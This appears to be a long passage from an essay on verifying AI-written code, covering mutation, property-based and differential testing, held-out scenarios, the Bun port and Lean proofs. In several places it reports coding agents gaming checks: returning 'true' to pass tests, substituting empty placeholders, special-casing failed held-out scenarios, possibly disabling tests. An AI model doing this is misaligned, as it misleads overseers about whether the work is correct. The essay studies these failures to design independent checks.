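These measures are hardest on people with no record yet. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can disproportionately affect good-faith first-time contributors. Treude and Baltes add that closing pull requests may remove the visible work project owners relied on to judge newcomers before giving them more responsibility. Many of Ladybird's maintainers started by sending changes to projects they cared about.

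Time spent reviewing a newcomer's code has often been an investment in a possible regular contributor. According to *You can contribute if you* (2026), the developers of the programming language Zig use this argument to justify banning AI-assisted contributions. Suppose a first review takes two hours, and one newcomer in ten becomes a regular contributor who later saves the maintainers 50 hours. On average, a first review then saves the maintainers five hours. If a flood of agent-written changes reduces the share who stay to one in fifty, the average saving falls to one hour, which is less than the review takes. Reading a short request before reviewing any code, as Ghostty's maintainers do, can make first reviews worthwhile again if it screens out enough people who would never have stayed.

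Maintainers also find it harder to teach. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), one says a newcomer's mistakes used to show a genuine effort to learn, but reviewing them now feels like "free work for robots". Another says they used to be able to tell from a change what had confused its author, but language models now obscure this. One project had stopped assigning tasks to contributors.

A project that turns newcomers away may manage well for years, since AI lets its maintainers write more of the code themselves. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) asks whether such a project can still replace those maintainers when they leave, since new maintainers have traditionally come from a project's contributors. Treude and Baltes propose comparing projects that restricted pull requests with similar ones that did not, to see whether newcomers find other ways to join.

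A few projects try to stay open to newcomers by reserving their easiest tasks for them. *You can contribute if you* found six, including the browser Firefox. But these tasks also attract low-quality submissions. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer whose project receives a flood of poor AI-written code within 24 hours of labelling a task as suitable for beginners.

Newcomers could instead build a record by reporting bugs, which Ladybird still welcomes. But AI has also made plausible bug reports easy to produce, and a maintainer may spend hours trying to reproduce a bug before finding that it doesn't exist. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports after receiving too many false ones.

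## Tests the producing system cannot shape

A company that can't rely on an agent's track record has to test each new piece of work. The results are strong evidence only if the expected answers come from a source other than the agent that wrote the code. If the agent wrote a clinic's billing program, for example, the clinic's bookkeeper could supply the right charges, or the company could compare the new program's charges with those from an older one. The agent can still write and run most of the tests, as long as it doesn't decide which answers are right.

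### Mutation testing

Inozemtseva and Holmes compared sets of tests using mutation testing, in which a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests catch a changed copy, called a mutant, if at least one of them passes on the original program but fails on the mutant.

Suppose the agent has repaired the function that lost a cent, so that it now adds any spare cents to the last charge:

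```python
def instalments(total_cents, months):
    charges = [total_cents // months] * months
    spare = total_cents % months
    if spare > 0:
        charges[-1] += spare
    return charges
```

One mutant might subtract the spare cents instead of adding them. A test that splits 300 euros over three months would still pass, because there are no spare cents. A test that expects 33.33, 33.33 and 33.34 euros for a 100-euro bill would fail, so it would catch the mutant. Another mutant might replace `spare > 0` with `spare >= 0`. No test can catch that one, because adding zero cents changes nothing. Testers call it an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score:

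mutation score = faults detected / (faults inserted − faults that change nothing)

If the tests catch 69 of 100 inserted faults, and 8 of the 100 change nothing, the score is 69/92, or 75 percent.

Meta has used mutants, which are versions of code with deliberately inserted faults, to decide which tests to add. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that ran on seven of the company's platforms in late 2024. A language model inserted faults resembling past privacy faults into 10,795 classes (units of code). In 9,095 of them, it produced a mutant that passed every existing test. The tool classified about half of these mutants as equivalent to the original code, leaving 4,660. For 571 of those, it wrote a test that the current code passed and the mutant failed.

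Nearly half of the new tests (277) did not increase line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded them. In trials at WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests, although they considered only 36 percent relevant to privacy. The tests can't reveal a fault that the code already has, because each one has to pass on the current code.

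Recognizing equivalent mutants is difficult, and no method can do it in every case. Meta's detector found 47 percent of them on its own and 96 percent with simple preprocessing. If a detector found only 4 of the 8 in the example above, the score would be 69/96, or 72 percent.

Agents' own tests often do badly on this measure. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents write a full set of tests for each of 165 existing applications, working from a detailed specification without seeing the program. The researchers then ran each set on the real application and on an average of 74 mutants, each of which broke one requirement. They also had the agents write programs from the same specifications and ran the benchmark's reference tests on those programs.

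| Model | Reference tests that its program passed | Its own tests that the real application passed | Mutants that its own tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.8% | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.4% | 74.1% | 19.3% |

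The better agents understood the specifications well, but their tests often left out the inputs that would expose a fault. For example, one specification required a command to accept several files. A mutant ignored the second file, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed this because its test supplied only one. Running Sol with more reasoning raised its score from 31.3 to 46.5 percent, at about five times the cost. The researchers designed each mutant to break as little as possible, so the same tests would probably score higher on ordinary mutants.

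Surviving mutants can also point a reviewer to code the task did not require. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that on SWE-bench Verified, agents' own tests caught 73.2 percent of mutants in required code but only 31.2 percent in unrequired code.

The main drawback is the computer time required. Running a five-minute set of tests on 1,000 mutants takes 83 hours, although many machines can share the work. The method also assumes that tests which catch small inserted faults will catch more complicated ones. *AgentAssay* (2026) states this assumption explicitly.

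Even a perfect score doesn't show that the tests check for the right results. If the agent takes "monthly" to mean every 30 days, its test will fail on a mutant that charges patients every 31 days. The mutant counts as caught, and the score rises. A tool also can't insert a fault into code that doesn't exist, such as a refund rule the agent left out.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a person states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to break it. The test below uses Hypothesis, a Python tool, to check that the charges add up to the bill and that no two differ by more than a cent.

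```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(total=st.integers(1, 1_000_000), months=st.integers(1, 24))
def test_split(total, months):
    charges = instalments(total, months)
    assert sum(charges) == total
    assert max(charges) - min(charges) <= 1
```

The repaired function breaks the second rule. The tool might first find this with a bill of 500 euros over 12 months, which the function splits into eleven charges of 41.66 euros and one of 41.74. It then looks for simpler inputs that still fail, a process called shrinking, until it reaches 2 cents over three months. The function puts both cents in the last month, which makes the mistake easy to see. The earlier test with a 100-euro bill passes because that bill leaves only one spare cent.

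Rules can catch cases that nobody thought of individually. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* warns that ordinary unit tests give little protection when the developer and the model forget the same unusual case. A rule also brings in outside knowledge if its author understands the business. Suppose the clinic's bookkeeper says no patient should pay twice in one calendar month. The tool will soon generate a plan that starts on 1 January, and code that charges every 30 days will charge that patient again on 31 January.

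Agents can also find useful rules, at least for mature software. The developers of Hypothesis report that Claude wrote and ran tests of such rules by itself and found real bugs in the widely used Python packages numpy and pandas. An agent has much less to work from when it tests an instalment feature requested in two paragraphs.

A failed test sometimes means the rule is wrong. Marmelab's *Property Based Testing in Javascript* (2019) tested the false rule that a certain function returns 91 for every whole number. The tool fast-check found an exception and reduced it to 102, for which the function correctly returns 92. Another tool, JSVerify, missed the exception with its default settings because it didn't generate numbers that large.

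The choice of inputs matters as much as the rule. If a fault affects one bill in 10,000, 1,000 random bills have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. A rule about refunds can pass thousands of times without testing anything if the tool rarely generates a cancelled plan. Extra inputs take little effort to generate, but somebody has to work out the rules and make sure the tool generates the cases they apply to.

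### Differential testing

Differential testing uses another program as the oracle. A team runs both programs on the same inputs and investigates every disagreement. The method became well known through Csmith, which Yang and colleagues used to generate programs for testing compilers.

Suppose the booking company replaces its old billing program. It can run both versions on last year's 50,000 bills, using a private copy so that no patient gets charged again. If the versions disagree on 40 bills, someone has to find out why. Perhaps 25 have the spare cent in a different month, which the company allows, 12 reveal an old tax mistake, and 3 reveal new faults. At ten minutes per bill, checking all 40 takes less than seven hours.

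The comparison will miss any fault that both programs share, so it is much weaker when one agent writes both from the same unclear request, since both may charge every 30 days. Old behaviour can also be ambiguous. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of translating C code that adds two numbers. The translator can't tell whether the original developer relied on what a particular compiler does when the result is too large to store, or knew that this would never happen.

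Testers with access to a trusted program can still fail to try the right inputs. When Egashira and colleagues let agents run the original application while writing tests, their tests' mutation scores did not improve. Old bills or randomly generated ones can supply inputs that the agent would not have chosen.

### Held-out scenarios

A team can also keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them. The clinic's bookkeeper might write 20 scenarios, such as a patient who cancels after paying two of three instalments, and list the refund due in each. The team runs these tests only after the agent has finished.

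The team also has to make sure it runs the original tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reset the test files and restored the developers' versions before running them, so the agent's changes to the tests could not affect the result.

Held-out scenarios become less informative each time the agent gets feedback from them. If a report says that a cancellation on 31 January fails, the agent can add a special case for that date and leave the general fault in place. Even a bare verdict of pass or fail reveals something. Suppose a faulty version has a 5 percent chance of passing all the scenarios by luck. If the agent submits 20 faulty versions whose chances are independent, and the team accepts any that pass, the probability of accepting a faulty one is

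1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The team can limit this by keeping a second set of scenarios for one final check. When the code fails a scenario, the team can tell the agent which general requirement it broke without revealing the scenario, then write a new one to test the same requirement. This takes more of the bookkeeper's time. Hiding tests may also leave more tasks unfinished, as it did on ImpossibleBench.

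Passing 20 randomly chosen scenarios would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. The bookkeeper will probably choose difficult cases instead, which is better for finding faults but makes it harder to estimate how often they occur. Her scenarios will also miss any situation she didn't think of.

### Peter Lavigne's experiment

In March 2026, the programmer Peter Lavigne combined several of these methods to see what he would need to use unread AI-written code in production. Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026) quotes his conclusion that he must always verify such code but doesn't always have to review it. He defines reviewing as reading the code line by line, while verifying can also mean relying on machine-enforced constraints.

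*Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026) describes checks on an AI agent's solution to FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Property-based tests ran the code on many numbers, mutation testing checked those tests for gaps, and another check covered side effects, such as writing to a file. The agent revised its code until it met all the constraints.

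Lavigne did the experiment himself and published the code so that others could repeat it. He acknowledges that setting up the checks currently takes more effort than reading the code. This is unsurprising for FizzBuzz, because a complete set of rules for its output is about as long as the program. The effort would be more worthwhile for a long, complicated program whose answers can be checked by simple rules.

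In *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code*, a Hacker News discussion of the experiment, most of the objections concern larger programs. Commenters asked who would write the tests and pointed out that real systems have several processes that change shared data. One asked what would happen when such a system failed at three in the morning and nobody had ever read the code. Another rejected Lavigne's suggestion that people might treat AI-written code like a compiler's output and stop caring whether it is readable. The experiment can't settle these objections because FizzBuzz has no shared data and will probably never need maintenance.

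### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells access-management software, has applied similar ideas to much larger programs. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team that forbids people to write or review code. Its agents initially took shortcuts. For example, they could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true".

The team responded by writing scenarios that describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't change them. A language model judges the results, and the team calculates "satisfaction", the share of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

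An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and 970 of the 1,000 runs are satisfactory. Satisfaction is then 97 percent. But if all 30 failures occur in the scenario where a departing employee loses access, the software handles that task correctly only 40 percent of the time.

StrongDM's agents test their code against copies of services such as Slack, Jira and Okta, so they can run thousands of scenarios per hour without disturbing the real ones. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* that agents built the copies from the services' public documentation. The team also aimed to make the copies fully compatible with popular software libraries that connect to those services. An agent that misreads the documentation could build the same mistake into both the product and the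 copy, but checking the copy against libraries the agents didn't write may expose it.

The evidence that the factory produces good software comes mainly from StrongDM. Willison visited in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations, but a demonstration can't show how often the software fails for customers. McCarthy gives no defect rates. The agents keep revising their code until it meets the scenarios, and McCarthy doesn't mention a final set of scenarios from which they never get feedback. StrongDM has published some of its software, including a data store with about 32,000 lines of code, so outsiders can at least inspect that.

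Willison finds using held-out scenarios fascinating and compares it to hiring an outside testing team, but he questions the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* is more concerned about responsibility, objecting that a company building security software has treated human review as an obstacle and arguing that existing regulation isn't prepared for this. Better scenarios wouldn't answer that objection, because somebody would still have to be responsible for the faults the scenarios missed.

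### The port of Bun

Jarred Sumner had much more to check against when he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Sumner asked Claude to translate the old code closely, without redesigning it, and had other instances of Claude compare the two versions.

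The rewrite took 11 days, with about 64 instances of Claude working at once, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full automated test run. Sumner merged the new version once all the tests passed on all six platforms. The Linux run alone contained 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks.

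The agents could see these tests, unlike held-out scenarios, but the tests were still strong evidence because people had used them to check Bun before the port began. However, an agent could have disabled some of them. Earlier, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. He therefore checked that the tests were running, and reports that none were skipped or deleted.

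Even this many tests missed 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port but not after. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the code updated a list of files inside an internal check. Zig always ran that check, but Rust removed it from the version for users, so the list stopped being updated.

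Another regression shows why comparing a port with the old program can miss inherited faults. The port copied an indexing mistake from the Zig version and lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the new limit, and the old mistake then made the program crash.

Some confirmation came from outside the Bun team. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code was already using the port. Sumner also quotes Alexey Orlenko of the database company Prisma, who said the port handled memory leaks and a connection failure that had caused problems at the company. But by 19 July, Bun had released the port only in a test version, so many users had not tried it. Sumner's team later ran 100 billion generated inputs through the parts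 of Bun that read files and code, which led to about 15 more fixes.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust against criticism from Zig's creator, stressing Sumner's written porting guide and his trial run on three files. Those precautions probably prevented many faults, but the case for the port depends more on the test results. On maintenance, Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig version will understand the Rust one because the two are so similar. A main reason for choosing Rust was to let its compiler prevent memory faults, but the compiler doesn't enforce all of its safety rules in about 4 percent of the new code.

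### Replacements and new features

An existing program makes a replacement easier to verify because it can supply an expected result for almost any input. The booking company could use its 50,000 old bills as expected results. For a new feature, the bookkeeper would have to work out the expected results herself, and 50,000 of them at two minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours. Users also mostly want a replacement to do what the old program did, which settles many of the questions that a new request leaves open.

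Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that Bun could now move to probably any language in a week or two. That may be true of Bun, but developers would find such a move harder to verify in a project with few tests. They could still compare the old and new programs if they had realistic inputs and a way to run both.

A replacement that is easy to verify can still be hard to build. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion describes Anthropic's attempt to have agents write a C compiler as a failure. According to the commenter, the agents had thousands of good tests written by people, but kept creating new bugs when they fixed old ones. If that account is right, the tests correctly showed that the compiler wasn't ready.

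Most new features should also leave some existing behaviour unchanged. Patients who pay their bills in full should be charged exactly as before, so the booking company can run last year's bills through the program with and without the instalment feature. Any difference between the two sets of charges needs an explanation. This comparison can't determine what the company should refund when a patient cancels after the second instalment. The manager has to ask the clinics, and someone can then turn their answer into a rule or a held-out scenario.

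## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

A testing tool can try a rule about refunds on thousands of generated payment plans and still miss the one that breaks it. A mathematical proof covers every input at once. The repaired instalment function gives a short example. Let *T* be the bill in cents and *n* the number of months. Whole-number division gives a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*, with

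T = nq + r

The function creates *n* charges of *q* cents and adds *r* to the last one, so the charges add up to *nq* + *r*, which is the bill. This proof covers every bill and number of months, so nobody has to test particular amounts. There is no such proof for the rule that no two charges differ by more than a cent, because the function breaks that rule.

### What a proof checker lets a person skip

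The proof for a real program may be longer than the program, so reading it would save a reviewer no time. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the reviewer doesn't have to read it. The producer writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no ingenuity, even if finding the proof required a great deal. The kernel will reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so the producer's reputation no longer matters much.

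*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof. Someone who wants to use the program doesn't need to read the implementation or the proof, but has to read the specification, trust the checker and accept the assumptions behind the proof. Some of these assumptions are visible in the proof itself. Lean's `sorry` keyword stands in for a missing proof, and users can also add axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Other assumptions concern things outside the program. Even if the instalment code is proved to request each charge once, a customer can still be charged twice if the payment provider sometimes processes a request twice.

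In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used this arrangement for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 47,000 hours to read at ten seconds a line. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it about a day later. They ran several independent checkers, in case a bug in one let an invalid step through. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The communities also checked an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

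Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is true only if the statement they checked is the Riemann Hypothesis, and no kernel can establish that. According to ASCII's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か*, two independent tools compared the statement with Mathlib's standard definition and found that they matched. This check required an accepted definition, which the booking company does not have for instalment plans.

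### Sorting a list

Suppose a company asks an agent for a program that sorts numbers, and its only requirement is that the output is in order. This Lean code meets the requirement:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a program that takes any list and returns an empty one. The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a number after it. An empty list has no numbers that could be out of order, so the proof takes one step and Lean accepts it.

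The company forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The full specification is

```lean
(sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

where `∧` means "and", and `Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other. Even "the same items" needs care. If it meant only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. `Perm` rules this out because it counts repeats.

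For whole numbers, these two requirements allow exactly one output for each input, but they don't limit how long the program takes. A program that tried every arrangement until it found an ordered one would satisfy them, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, and trying them at a billion a second could take 77 years. If the company later sorts patients by surname, the requirements also don't determine which of two patients called Smith comes first.

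With a proof checker, a person reads these two requirements instead of the sorting program. The requirements are much shorter, but a mistake in them does more damage because the checker will then certify a program that does the wrong thing. The reader can look for such mistakes by checking whether a program that returns nothing, or returns its input unchanged, would meet the specification. If so, the specification is incomplete. The reader can also test the specification on examples. For the input 3, 1, 2, it should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject both 1, 2 and 1, 2, 4. The assumptions must also be able to hold at the same time. A theorem about payment plans that last more than 24 months and less than 12 is true of every program, since no such plan exists.

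### How well AI systems write verified programs

Several benchmarks require an AI system to write a program and a proof together. *VERINA* (2025) and CLEVER also require it to write the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) supplies the specification and uses "vericoding" to mean writing formally verified code from it. *P³* (2026) compares these benchmarks with others and adds Lean4Commit0, which draws on real software libraries.

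| Benchmark | Tasks | Language | What the AI system writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, May 2025 | 189 programming problems | Lean | Specification, program and proof |
| CLEVER | Problems adapted from HumanEval, a set of short coding exercises | Lean | Specification, program and proof |
| Vericoding, September 2025 | 12,504 specifications | Dafny, Verus and Lean | Program and proof |
| AlgoVeri, February 2026 | Classical algorithms | Dafny, Verus and Lean | Program and proof |
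| Lean4Commit0, August 2026 | Code from GitHub libraries | Lean | Program and proof |

In Bursuc and colleagues' tests, standard language models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas Lean usually needs more of the proof written out. The three sets of tasks also differ in size, so some of the gap may come from the tasks themselves. On the narrower job of verifying programs in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent within a year.

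These results are more than a year old, and the 27 percent for Lean is probably far below what current systems can do, given the Lean proofs that AI systems produced in 2026. A more lasting limitation is that most of the benchmarks consist of short, self-contained problems, so success on them is weak evidence about a billing system with 60 changed files. Lean4Commit0 uses real libraries, which brings its tasks closer to ordinary software.

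A failed attempt at a proof also does less harm than a failed attempt at ordinary code, because the checker rejects it. An agent with a 27 percent chance of success on each independent try has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The real figure is lower, because the agent will fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. But repeated tries don't make the checker more likely to accept an invalid proof, whereas an agent that keeps submitting faulty code to held-out scenarios will eventually pass some by luck. Extra tries at a proof become dangerous only if the specification has a gap that the agent could find.

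*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. The port may be the most substantial piece of AI-written verified software. The compiler already had a specification and a proof, so the agents didn't have to decide what a correct compiler does, but they did have to carry the definitions over accurately. If a port changes the meaning of one C instruction, its proof may still pass, but the compiler will be proved correct for a slightly different language.

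### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has recently published mathematical results both with and without machine-checked proofs. In August 2026 it published ten results, and the model that found them also formalized each argument in Lean, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation that gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean formalizations, and OpenAI warned that some of the rest might contain errors.

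The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further papers relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14, some to repair a proof and one to correct a citation. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only problems OpenAI noticed within a day.

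A model that rarely writes a false proof can still produce a collection with many of them if it attempts enough problems. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems correctly and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2 percent of the other 3,700. Of its 374 apparent solutions, 74, or about 20 percent, are wrong. A proof checker would reject all 74, provided that the formal statements expressed the problems correctly.

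Outside mathematicians have worked through the collection slowly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. By late November, OpenAI had corrected more papers whose flaws invalidated their conclusions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the results without a Lean check.

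Even the number of formalized results is uncertain. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and labelled 19 as having their main result formalized, but notes that for at least two of those 19 it inspected only part of what the family claims.

### When the proof and the claim differ

Two of the manuscripts concern a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis places certain points, the non-trivial zeros, on a single line, while the manuscripts claim only that none lies beyond a fixed boundary. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that in October the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques had contributed to the work, said he believed one of the manuscripts was correct. Alpöge's proof has since established that both reach a true conclusion, because the full hypothesis implies the weaker one, but it does not establish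 whether their arguments are valid.

Similarly, when a manuscript comes with its own Lean proof, the Lean proof can be valid even though the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of this that used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

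Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one, an estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution that differs from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two proofs. Readers can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but they have to check any step in the paper that they want to build on.

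A difference in the statement is more serious than a difference in the argument. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) reports that one manuscript in the October collection requires a two-dimensional object, but its formalization leaves that requirement out. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation. People also leave out conditions. In 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its AI system had solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for about 30 years. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), Erdős had omitted an important condition in two of his three papers discussing the problem. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result, and the system had produced a machine-checked proof of this easier version.

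An announcement can also claim more than was proved, even when the formal statement is correct. OpenAI said it had proved the existence part of a famous problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the blogger and Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objects that the released Lean code proves a weak form of existence, which doesn't satisfy the official problem description without further properties. Woit is a harsh critic of the project, but his objection doesn't depend on an error in the proof.

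Suppose a software company's agent proves something about a patient-billing function in Lean and then deploys a separate version in Python. The proof would not cover the Python code that charges patients. The company would need to run the verified version or get separate evidence that the two behave alike.

### Cheap proofs and missing specifications

Optimists hope that AI will make formal verification affordable for ordinary software. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* describes investors' interest in guarantees that the software in aircraft, nuclear power plants and cloud services will behave as specified. Companies have traditionally had to pay experts to write the proofs behind such guarantees, but AI systems can now do much of this work. Two of OpenAI's formalizations were fast for work of their difficulty. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate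 de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach their Navier–Stokes result and another 17 to formalize and check it. The Yang–Mills formalization took longer, finishing 37 days after the written proof, judging by the dates in an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

Optimists are probably right that proofs will become easy to produce. Suppose a verified component used to take 10 days of work on the specification and 90 on the proof. If the proof takes no work, a company that already verifies its software goes from 100 days of work to 10, while a company that has never written a specification has to add 10 days of work to start verifying.

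Much of that work is making sure the specification is right. Researchers have begun to reduce how much a person must read. *LeanReviewBench* notes that, for the main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion, a tool selected 14 of 227 connected items for human review. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each condition of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the original paper, so that the paper's author can confirm them one at a time. In one case, this spared the author from reading about 26,000 lines of Lean. Trying to prove the claims also exposed mistakes. In a paper with 29 results, *PaperFormalizer* proved 20 and showed that two were false and could not be repaired.

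These tools start from a theorem that somebody has already stated carefully. The manager's two paragraphs about instalments are much less precise. An agent could turn them into a formal specification, but if it misreads "monthly" there too, it will prove that the program meets a specification with the wrong charge dates. The clinic's bookkeeper could catch this without reading Lean if the agent showed her the charge dates that its specification requires for a few sample plans. The company could also use her rules for property-based tests, which need no proof and work on the existing Python code.

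Some parts of the feature are precise enough to specify in full. The charges must add up to the bill, a cancelled plan must create no further charges, and no patient may see another's plan. A fault in any of these could be expensive, and the requirements are short enough for people at the company to discuss and agree on. The layout of the payment page has no comparable specification, and writing one would take longer than showing the page to a few clinics. If requirements such as the refund rules change after release, an agent can redo the proof, but somebody has to decide the new rules.

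Maintainability and usefulness are harder still. A company can formally require that no function exceed 50 lines, but an agent could satisfy this by splitting a confusing function into ten confusing pieces. OpenAI's August results show a similar limit in mathematics. All ten had Lean proofs, but Scientific American reports that experts complained that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. A proof checker cannot check whether an idea is new or whether anyone needs the result.

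Maintainability may matter less if agents can rewrite a program and prove it correct again after every change. This argument is strong for a sorting function or a compiler, where the specification covers nearly everything users care about. It is weaker for the booking software, because a rewrite could preserve every proved property and still change behavior that nobody specified, such as the order in which a receptionist sees the day's unpaid bills.

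## AI systems as code reviewers

A proof covers only behaviour that somebody has specified, and nobody has specified most of what the booking software does. An AI reviewer can still examine that code. Like a human colleague, it can infer from the request and the rest of the program what the code should probably do, and it works faster and costs less. However, its approval may add little to the coding agent's own checks, particularly if the same model wrote the code.

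### From CriticGPT to a reviewer that runs code

OpenAI developed CriticGPT, an early AI code reviewer, to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for training. If these raters overlook a bug, training can reward faulty code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how CriticGPT was trained, mainly on code with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, explained each one in writing and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Training rewarded CriticGPT for writing critiques that the contractors would rank highly.

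CriticGPT caught more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors who reviewed the code without its help. Those contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, though they sometimes didn't know the libraries it used. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred a model's critique to a person's 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but contractors who edited its critiques made fewer false claims and caught about as many bugs as it did alone.

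CriticGPT was given only a question and ChatGPT's answer, which is too little for judging a change to a large program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can search the whole repository and run code. To review the instalment feature, such a system might start with the changed lines and then search the rest of the program for code that handles cancellations. One possible fault is that a cancelled plan still has charges waiting. To test for this, the reviewer could create a plan in its private copy, cancel it, run the billing job and check for a new charge. If it can't run the job, it has to estimate from the code how likely the fault is. It then reports the possible faults that clear a certain threshold.

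OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could use the repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

### When a comment is worth making

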